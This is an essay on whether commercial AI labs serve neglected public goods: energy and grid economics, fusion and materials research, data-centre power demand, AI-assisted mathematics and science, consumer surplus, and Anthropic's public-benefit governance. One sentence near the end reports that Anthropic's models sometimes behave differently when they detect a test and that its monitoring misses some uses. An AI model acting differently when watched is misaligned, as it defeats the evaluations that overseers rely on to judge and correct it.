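Cheaper drug discovery may help most with diseases that no company is interested in treating. A charity looking for a sleeping sickness drug can't spend billions on failures, so saving $20 million per candidate with a free AI model could determine whether it starts. It would still have to raise the $100 million for each trial, so an AI laboratory that donated only computing time would leave it with a promising molecule that it couldn't afford to test.

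## Energy: unpriced benefits and the industry's own demand for power

Unlike patients, who want a medicine for themselves, electricity customers have little reason to pay extra for clean power, because it runs a fridge no better than power from a coal plant. An AI laboratory that works on energy also has unusual customers, since many are regulated monopolies.

### Why energy work may pay a developer little

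Suppose an AI-designed battery lets a power company burn less gas, cutting its annual fuel bill by $100 million and its annual carbon dioxide emissions by a million tonnes. At $185 a tonne, the damage estimate that Acemoglu uses, the lower emissions are worth another $185 million a year. Without a carbon price, the company gains only the fuel saving, so it would pay at most $100 million a year for something worth $285 million. The developer could still capture up to 35 per cent of the value, far more than the 2 per cent in the antibiotic example, so clean energy can be profitable even though unpriced emissions make it less profitable than it should be.

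Regulated utilities can be a bigger obstacle. Regulators typically let them recover their costs from customers and earn a set return on the equipment they own. Suppose a utility could relieve a crowded stretch of grid with a new $500 million line or with $20 million of software that gets more out of the existing wires. At an allowed return of 10 per cent, the line earns lenders and shareholders $50 million in its first year. The software earns them nothing if the regulator treats it as a running cost. The software would save customers $480 million, but the utility has a reason to build the line. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, describes this bias in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

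New materials take so long to reach the market that a patent may run out first. Researchers in Texas published their work on lithium iron phosphate, a cheap battery material, in 1997. Western carmakers adopted it widely only in the 2020s, and the main patents expired in 2022.

Grid data are also hard to get. A start-up that wants to predict which transformers will fail needs years of records, which utilities keep in old and incompatible systems. According to the IEA, open-data policies cover only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because detailed grid records would also help an attacker.

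### Controlling a fusion plasma

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. A tokamak, the most common type of experimental reactor, uses magnets to hold a ring of extremely hot gas, or plasma, away from the chamber walls. The plasma shifts constantly, so a controller has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained an AI controller for fusion plasma by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gets a score for the results. They trained it in a simulator and then used it to run the centre's tokamak. In results published in 2022, it controlled 19 magnetic coils at once and held the plasma in several shapes for a few seconds at most. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used a similar method on a US government-funded tokamak in San Diego. Their system predicted a common instability up to 300 milliseconds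 ahead and adjusted the plasma to avoid it.

More recent work has concentrated on SPARC, a fusion machine that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is developing. In 2025, Commonwealth and two US national laboratories announced a model that calculates which parts of SPARC's inner wall are shielded by other parts from the most intense heat. The model was trained on about 1,000 simulations and does in milliseconds a calculation that used to take about half an hour. DeepMind began working with Commonwealth the same year to simulate SPARC's plasma and look for better ways to control it.

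Public money paid for the tokamaks in Lausanne and San Diego, while Google paid for DeepMind's share of the work. Google has also invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, so it could profit if fusion works. All of this is still research, and better plasma control would not by itself solve the other problems of a fusion power station, such as breeding enough fuel and finding walls that survive years of bombardment.

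### Running the grid and connecting new plants

AI is already used on ordinary power grids. One method learns which sensor readings tend to precede a breakdown, so engineers can repair equipment early. The IEA reports that AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers in the United States and significantly reduce outages, but its source is C3.ai, which sells such tools. Another system adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries when power is scarce. It can cut demand by 2 gigawatts (GW), about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Customers can pay for such a system with the money it saves them, so the market for it works reasonably well.

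The queue to join the grid is a harder problem. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Before connecting a project, engineers simulate how power would flow with it running and another part of the grid out of service. If another project in the queue drops out, they may have to repeat the work. An AI model can check applications for errors, or learn to approximate the calculations so that engineers run the full simulation only for doubtful cases.

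PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced in April 2025 that it would work with Google and Tapestry, an Alphabet project, on AI tools for its interconnection queue. Google has an interest in this work because its data centres need that grid. In a trial for MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, a program called SUGAR took 10 days to reproduce the first phase of a study that had taken nearly two years. SUGAR relies mainly on conventional optimisation, so the trial is better evidence that automation can speed up these studies than that AI can.

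Faster connection studies would not add power lines, but the IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could together allow up to 1,600 GW of waiting projects onto the grid in the near term. Regulators would have to change the rules, and the utilities that would install the technology earn more from building new lines. Most successes with AI in the energy sector so far have been individual cases rather than system-wide changes.

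### Searching for materials

A computer can estimate a crystal's energy from its arrangement of atoms and use that to predict whether the crystal is stable or would tend to break down into other compounds. The standard method, which solves approximate equations for the electrons, is slow. An AI model trained on past results can estimate the energy quickly, so researchers can save the slow method for checking the best candidates.

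DeepMind used this approach in its GNoME project. In 2023 it reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and published the 380,000 it considered most stable. At the same time, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded in 2024 that it had made no new materials. They argued that software had misread X-ray measurements, and had counted known compounds as new when the predicted structure gave two metals separate, orderly positions but the real compound mixed them at random across those positions. The A-Lab's leaders replied that their aim was to demonstrate an autonomous laboratory, and that a human could analyse the samples better.

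The same problem came up again in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes crystals with properties the user asks for instead of screening a list. Its developers asked for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and the one their partners made measured 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the material was a compound first reported in 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data. Microsoft had acknowledged that the crystal was disordered, and its stiffness was fairly close to the request, but a known compound is poor evidence that the system can discover new ones.

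A third dispute concerned a 2024 economics paper by an MIT doctoral student, which claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials when they had an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn, so the figure could no longer be used as evidence that AI was transforming materials research.

AI has had a more modest success with batteries. The IEA describes a search at a US laboratory in which AI predicted materials' properties 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation and reduced years of work to a few days. One candidate might cut a battery's lithium content by about 70 per cent. Microsoft supplied the AI and computing, while the publicly funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory made and tested the material. A manufacturer still has to find out whether the battery survives thousands of charges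 and whether a factory can make it cheaply, and AI has not shortened those steps nearly as much.

### How much power data centres use

The laboratories affect energy more immediately as buyers of electricity. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before and about 1.7 per cent of world demand. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent. The IEA's spring report projected that the total would reach 950 TWh in 2030, and its *World Energy Outlook* raised this to about 1,000 TWh in November, as Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. These totals cover all data centres, including those for banking and video streaming.

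Energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are using AI for much more, and a long task for an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. By 2030, according to Kitson, gas will supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for large US data centres, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Renewables will supply around 70 per cent in the European Union.

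The IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, only about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's power sector. If each tonne causes $185 of damage, those emissions would still cause about $65 billion of damage a year, much of it not included in the price data centres pay for power.

Physical limits may hold growth back. A company can build a data centre in one or two years, but may wait five or more for a gas turbine. Transformers, transmission lines and memory chips are also in short supply. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, cites 93 large "AI factories" with a planned capacity of around 50 GW. That is roughly Britain's peak demand, according to Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site. It adds that in some of the main markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole grid's current peak.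 Developers often apply in several places for one project, so they will not build all of the planned data centres.

The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of world energy consumption. Data-centre demand of 1,000 TWh equals 3.6 exajoules. This comparison favours AI, because the data centres will almost certainly use the power, while the savings depend on thousands of factories and building owners adopting the tools.

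### What the companies disclose

As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, made a net-zero pledge or published a sustainability report, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026). Bloomberg noted that even ExxonMobil has published sustainability reports for years. Anthropic had, however, joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal.

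The large cloud companies disclose more. Google's 2025 environmental report put its emissions 51 per cent above their 2019 level. But when a laboratory rents its computers, most of its emissions can appear in another company's accounts, where outsiders can't separate them from those of other tenants. Figures per query don't supply the missing information. Google said in 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 100-watt bulb uses in nine seconds, but the figure doesn't cover a coding agent that runs for hours.

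### Contracts and power plants

Companies that need a lot of electricity may pay for new ways to produce it. They usually sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output, which helps the owner borrow money to build the plant. According to the IEA, technology companies signed around 40 per cent of all corporate agreements for renewable power in 2025. The agreements held by data-centre companies cover nearly half as much electricity as the sector uses.

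The newer technologies have attracted more publicity, but the deals differ greatly in how firmly they commit anyone.

| Source of power | What companies have agreed or planned | How firm it is | When the power arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing nuclear plants | 7.1 GW from 2024 to early 2026 | Mostly firm, for up to 25 years | Some plants already run, and Three Mile Island's restart has a 2027 target |
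| Small modular reactors | 45 GW | Mostly looser deals without firm financing | First reactors around 2030 |
| New types of geothermal | Up to 150 MW for Meta from Sage Geosystems, among others | Signed purchase agreements | First commercial project in 2026 or 2027 |
| Fusion | 50 MW for Microsoft from Helion and 200 MW for Google from Commonwealth | Signed, but the technology is unproven | Targets of 2028 and the early 2030s |
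| Gas plants at data centres | Over 100 GW planned | About 5.6 GW under construction | 15–27 GW may be running by 2030 |

Small modular reactors are nuclear reactors that could be built largely in factories from standard parts. Some of the announcements behind the 45 GW figure are only memoranda of understanding, and the IEA warns that a retreat by AI companies would be a serious setback for the technology. The contracts with existing nuclear plants are firm, but not all of them add electricity to the grid. Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant, which was already supplying the grid. Microsoft's contract for about 835 MW should add supply, because it involves restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island.

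Storage may be a more useful by-product. AI training can make a data centre's demand jump within a fraction of a second, so operators need batteries to smooth it. The IEA thinks they could install 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. One operator has signed a contract for a battery four times the size of the previous record. If such orders bring down the price of long-duration storage, wind and solar farms will benefit without having paid for it. But the same demand for power is also financing gas plants, which will need customers for decades.

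### Whether other customers pay more

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so the price of each megawatt-hour includes $100 of those costs. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh a year and the grid can supply it from spare capacity, that figure falls to $83. If the utility instead has to spend another $400 million a year on lines and power plants to serve it, the figure rises to $117, unless the data centre pays the extra $400 million itself.

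The IEA found that American states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally did not have larger price rises, though state averages can hide local effects and most of the data-centre boom came later. PJM's grid, which includes the world's densest cluster of data centres in Virginia, gives more reason for concern. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years, and prices reached the regulatory cap in the two most recent auctions covered. Its independent monitor named expected demand from data centres as a key cause. Slow grid connections and changes to the auction rules also contributed. Forecasts may count speculative projects, so households could end up paying for power plants to serve data centres that are never built.

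Data centres could avoid much of this by using less power at the busiest times. The IEA calculates that if they were flexible for 0.1 to 1 per cent of the year (about 9 to 88 hours), existing power systems would have room for all the data centres it expects by 2035. But electricity costs a data centre much less than its chips do. An operator that idles its chips for an afternoon loses revenue, and most of the savings go to other grid users. Virginia has approved a separate tariff for very large users from January 2027, with minimum charges and exit fees, which should at least make it harder for them to shift costs onto other customers.

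### A better fit than medicine, or a worse one

Energy fits the critics' claim about prices better than medicine does. A drug company with a patent and insured patients can earn a lot from a useful drug. But the best customer for grid software may make more money by not buying it, and the developer may be paid nothing for the emissions the software prevents. The laboratories' own data centres also cause some of the unpriced harm in energy, which has no real equivalent in medicine.

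The claim that chips are going to the wrong work applies less well to energy. The IEA notes that the specialised models used in science and on the grid need only a tiny fraction of the computing used for frontier models, and many commercial energy tools still run on older, simpler methods. Moving chips from chatbots to energy would not give access to utilities' records or shorten the wait for transformers. Moving researchers might help more. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI, and from 2018 to 2024 the share of staff who were AI specialists was 40 per cent lower in utilities, oil, gas and mining than in industries such as finance and technology.

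Unlike with diseases of the poor, the laboratories and their suppliers also have a commercial reason to improve energy technology. But that commercial interest is limited to getting large amounts of reliable power near data centres as soon as possible. A cheaper reactor or a gas turbine would meet that need, but a cleaner way to make cement would not.

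## How commercially funded models also serve science and the public

An AI lab that does little work on medicine or energy can still help both fields by selling a general-purpose model that their researchers can use. This is the strongest argument for commercial AI. Programmers and office workers pay for the model's development, and once it exists, answering a biologist's questions costs only the computing time.

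No science budget could easily have replaced commercial funding for these models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, had about $9 billion for all of 2024.

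These spillovers may not justify a laboratory's choice of project, even when they are large. In the earlier example, the coding tool would have to provide another $28 billion in benefits to scientists and other outsiders to match the antibiotic project.

But that comparison assumes that society could have had the antibiotic project instead. Suppose investors put $100 billion into commercial models, and each dollar does a twentieth as much for science as a dollar spent directly on research. Science then gains the equivalent of $5 billion in research funding. If the investors would otherwise have bought office blocks, all of that is a gain, and it is more than a $2 billion public programme would provide. If a government could have directed the whole $100 billion into research, science has missed out on $95 billion. Critics usually compare commercial AI with the research that the same money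 could have bought, while the companies compare it with no investment at all.

On either comparison, science gains only if the skills that companies develop for customers carry over to research and researchers can afford and use the models. Researchers also need the data, laboratories and trials to turn an idea into a result.

### From programming to mathematics

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence that general-purpose models can do research. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the results were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. For 42 per cent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It has withdrawn three of the proofs and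 repaired 14.

Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Even if OpenAI spent $1,000 on every problem, including those it failed to solve, the total would be only $4 million, because investors and customers had already paid for the model.

One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, computers can't efficiently find even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

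It is less clear that the models learned mathematics from commercial work. Writing a Lean proof is a kind of programming, so some programming skill must carry over. But laboratories also train models directly on mathematics, partly because a computer can grade the answers. If models need direct training in every field, fields with few customers and no quick way to grade answers may not get it.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can attempt a proof many times, easily discard the failures, and do it all without new measurements. By contrast, researchers who want to check a predicted protein function have to make the protein and test it in a living system, as Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. AI's ability is uneven even on work that needs no lab. When Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work in November,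 none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The results' social value is also uncertain. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used in phones and medical scanners. For a billion data points, Aaronson's rough formula for the new running time gives a reduction of less than a trillionth. He still expects the ideas behind the 372 papers to have practical value once people understand them, but that may take a while. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help.

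### Which models scientists can afford

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

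A scientist's cost to ask a question of similar difficulty about each of a million published papers would have dropped from $300,000 to about $400. At that price, a student could pay for a project that previously needed a large grant.

The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before rivals catch up. If so, the competition that pressures laboratories to sell also gives users, including scientists, much of the benefit. Investors may be subsidizing some of the price cuts, but Anthropic's computing costs have fallen sharply relative to its revenue, so better technology probably matters more.

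Scientists who need the best available model gain much less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that running frontier-level models has become more expensive each year, though the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance has fallen. The best models may not be for sale. Outside mathematicians couldn't use the model that solved OpenAI's 372 problems, and OpenAI decided which problems to give it.

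AI companies also give away some computing. Anthropic provides model credits to researchers working on projects it considers high-impact. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reports that one round offered up to $30,000 each to as many as 50 projects. The total, at most $1.5 million, is about what Anthropic spends on computing every 20 minutes. Anthropic's discounted plans for academic laboratories may reach more people.

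Besides price, biologists face the problem that they often have to combine dozens of databases that store information in different formats. Anthropic built Claude Science partly to handle this, by putting the tools that researchers use most into one app (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wants to sell to drug companies, and academics benefit because they need much the same software.

### More ideas than experiments

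Many scientists already use these models. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and nearly half said they used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Most of the research team works for Google, which sells AI to scientists, and the time savings are the scientists' own estimates. Hall adds that the participants came from online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent users. Of the scientists who save time, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

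The survey also suggests that discoveries don't increase in proportion to the time saved. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Around 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

A growing backlog of untested ideas isn't necessarily bad, because a scientist with 50 ideas can pick a better one to test than a scientist with five. But faster desk work doesn't shorten the experiments. Suppose a study takes four months of reading, analysis and writing and eight months of experiments. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the study still takes 8.4 months. In medicine, clinical trials then add years.

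Robots could speed up the experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can do only limited kinds, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, predicts that physical research will advance less than digital research by 2030 and that this gap will create strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks. The prediction about incentives seems right for cancer drugs, since whoever tests one fastest can earn a lot, but not for drugs whose patients can't pay.

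Anthropic's drug-discovery programme targets neglected diseases that drug companies wouldn't pursue. R&D World reports that Anthropic presented the programme as a way to gain experience and credibility with the drug companies that might buy Claude Science. So a commercial motive has directed some effort towards patients who can't pay. But the executive who announced the programme did not say what Anthropic would do with a promising drug, which would need expensive trials.

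General-purpose models don't replace specialised ones. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use models such as Gemini mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and use specialised models to make predictions and generate data in their own fields. The two kinds work well together, but chatbot revenue won't produce another specialised model like AlphaFold unless someone decides to build it.

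In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use their models. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well, and less for the problems they called hardest. These findings are more believable because they are somewhat unflattering to the companies that published them. OpenAI also reports that 98 per cent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but it studied people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan.

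Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that scientists who use AI have more influence, but research that uses it covers a smaller range of topics. One likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data. If so, cheap general-purpose models could draw researchers away from neglected problems that lack good data.

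### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts are a clearer public benefit. Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, step by step. DeepMind's model, WeatherNext, learned from decades of past weather and storms how such changes usually unfold. It produces many slightly different forecasts for each storm, and the spread between them helps forecasters estimate how uncertain its path is.

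Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning, meaning that a three-day forecast can be as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A town could use that day to evacuate a hospital.

The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in 2025. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) compared the model's record with the centre's official forecasts up to early September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead, and their strength about as accurately. A 30 per cent improvement would reduce a 200-mile error to 140 miles.

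In October, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle near Destin. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted landfall in south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's predicted the right area from the start. One storm is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with DeepMind's good forecasts over two seasons.

This case is hard for critics to explain. Google can't charge everyone who uses the model's forecasts to avoid a storm, so it must capture only a tiny share of the benefit, yet it built the model and is releasing it openly. Other forecasters will be able to keep using the released version even if Google loses interest.

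But the forecasts are weak evidence for the spillover argument, because WeatherNext is a specialised model. Google chose to fund it from the profits of its other businesses, as it did with AlphaFold. Both models had decades of public data to learn from and a clear test of their predictions. Good publicity may be enough reward for such work when the data are free and the computing is cheap, but it is unlikely to justify a $100 million drug trial.

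### What users gain beyond what they pay

Most people who benefit from commercial AI aren't scientists, and much of what they gain doesn't appear in AI companies' accounts. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a $20 subscription has a surplus of $30 a month.

Free products have no price that could indicate their value, so researchers ask people how much they would have to be paid to give one up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) and found that American users of generative AI wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year. They estimated the main AI companies' American revenue from these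 products in 2024 at about $7 billion.

On those figures, the companies captured about 7 per cent of the combined total. The estimate is rough, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few very high answers can raise the average. It also leaves out harm to others, such as pollution from the data centres. Even if the true benefit were a quarter as large, users would have gained more than three times what the companies took in.

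This weakens the critics' case, because if most of the value of consumer chatbots also goes to people other than their developers, the gap between the share of value developers capture from commercial products and from neglected research is smaller than it looks. Developers may capture a larger share from coding tools, because a company that saves $1,000 of a programmer's time can afford to pay them a good part of that amount.

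### Needs that planners miss

Friedrich Hayek gave a more general defence of markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that knowledge of what people want and can do is scattered among millions of them, and that no central office could collect it all. Prices make up for this. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

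The history of AI products offers some evidence that customer demand can reveal valuable uses that experts miss. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and its popularity surprised even the company. A committee allocating the world's AI chips in early 2022 would probably have given very few to a chatbot. Despite its expertise, Google was slow to prioritize coding until customers were paying its rivals for it. Some of what people turned out to want also has high social value, such as having a diagnosis explained at two in the morning.

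But prices also give more weight to richer customers. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, a dollar is worth 50 times as much to a farmer who lives on $2,000 a year as to a lawyer who earns $100,000. Suppose the farmer would pay $5 a month for an assistant that identifies crop diseases, and the lawyer would pay $200 for one that drafts contracts. The farmer would gain more, since $5 is worth as much to him as $250 is to the lawyer, but a company choosing which to build would compare $5 with $200.

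Estimates of the benefit users get without paying for it have the same bias. A poor person may accept $10 to give up a chatbot while a rich person asks for $200, even when the chatbot matters more to the poor person.

Prices also give better information about things people can already buy than about things that don't exist yet. If thousands of customers leave for a rival's coding tool, a laboratory learns within weeks that it needs to improve its own. Patients can't switch to a cure that nobody has discovered, so the laboratory learns much less from sales figures about which disease to study.

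## Companies and foundations bound to a public purpose

A laboratory can't learn from sales figures which undiscovered cure to look for, so somebody in charge has to care about more than sales. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to build that into their structure. Each is a public benefit corporation, and at each a separate body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors. This could help neglected work if directors assign the company's own chips and staff to it, or if shareholders sell their shares and pay others to do it.

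### What the law requires of directors

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the General Corporation Law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't set weights for these, so a board could meet the requirement by giving shareholders' interests a great deal of consideration and the others only a little.

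In an article on Anthropic's share sale, Gadinis (2026) cites a July 2026 ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery. The court held that directors of a traditional corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while those of a public benefit corporation must also weigh other people's interests.

The difference between a public benefit corporation and an ordinary company is clearest when someone offers to buy it. Gadinis gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). In Gadinis's view, Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

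The difference is smaller in everyday decisions. An ordinary corporation may give to charity, and courts rarely overrule a board that can describe a generous project as good for the company in the long run. Google's parent, for example, is an ordinary corporation, and Google gave away AlphaFold's predictions.

Delaware law also protects directors who have to strike the balance. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares is not by itself a conflict, so a founder on the board with a $20 billion stake may vote on how much profit to give up.

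Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2 per cent would have cost $30 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Going public therefore made such a lawsuit possible for any pension fund. A patient who might have benefited from a cancelled project has no claim, because directors owe no legal duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help.

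The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well the company has done. The board chooses the standards, and it doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the charter or bylaws require it.

Directors have to balance shareholders' interests with the company's public purpose, but nobody can make them choose a particular result. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the corporate form makes this balancing "legally permissible" but does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. A charter could create an obligation by, for instance, reserving 5 per cent of the company's computing power for work on diseases of poor countries and letting an outside auditor sue if the company used less. Neither company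 has promised anything like that.

There is little relevant precedent. The publicly traded public benefit corporations that Ortutay names, including the glasses company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and none sells anything as contested as frontier AI.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good. To give directors a reason to take that commitment seriously, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who elect most of the board. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no shares in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

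Anthropic issues five classes of stock to separate voting power from financial stakes, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
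| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters put to shareholders | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders keep their majority however many new shares Anthropic sells, and would keep it even if each gave away 98 per cent of their stock. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's A shares. The F share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

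Accounts differ over who controls one of the board's seven seats. NPR reported that the trust appoints four directors and that the founders effectively control the other three. According to Ortutay, the trust elects only three by itself. It also nominates a seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of a board committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control that committee.

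The two accounts may both be right. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of directors. The word "generally" leaves room for a seat with extra conditions. In Ortutay's more specific account, the trust has four seats but can change the holder of one only if the founders' side agrees. That is probably closer to how the board would work in a dispute.

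If so, the trust lost some power in the share sale. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the earlier arrangement, under which the trust elected four of the seven directors outright. One of those four seats was empty at the time, so the trust's directors were not yet a majority, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. According to NPR, dissolving the trust now requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can block it and outside investors can no longer end the trust on their own.

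It is uncertain how much the shareholder vote adds. If the F share counts in it, seven founders voting together would already have 50.1 per cent. But Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees, and Mowshowitz also concluded from the October prospectus that it would take both groups. They may have been thinking of a separate vote for employees, or one in which the F share doesn't count.

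### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Tallarita argues that the trust might be abolished just when it mattered. Suppose the trustees want to test a very advanced model for a few more months, and the company would lose its lead because of the delay. The people who could abolish the trust all own stock, and the founders and employees together hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

Gadinis thinks the trust is weak even if it survives. It can't make everyday decisions. If the trustees dislike what managers are doing, they have to go to the trouble of replacing directors and may not be able to replace a majority. He also thinks Anthropic has done better at writing rules for itself than at checking whether it follows them. Insiders usually learn of a corporate failure long before outsiders. Anthropic has warned that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and that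 its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them. According to Gadinis, the company is working on an evaluator to deal with this.

He is writing about safety, but poor monitoring would also make it hard to enforce a fair balance between products and science. A shareholder can't sensibly ask whether the board neglected research on disease if nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips between the two.

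Another law professor, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, worries more about the trustees themselves. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), he calls choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or made the trust less independent of the people it oversees.

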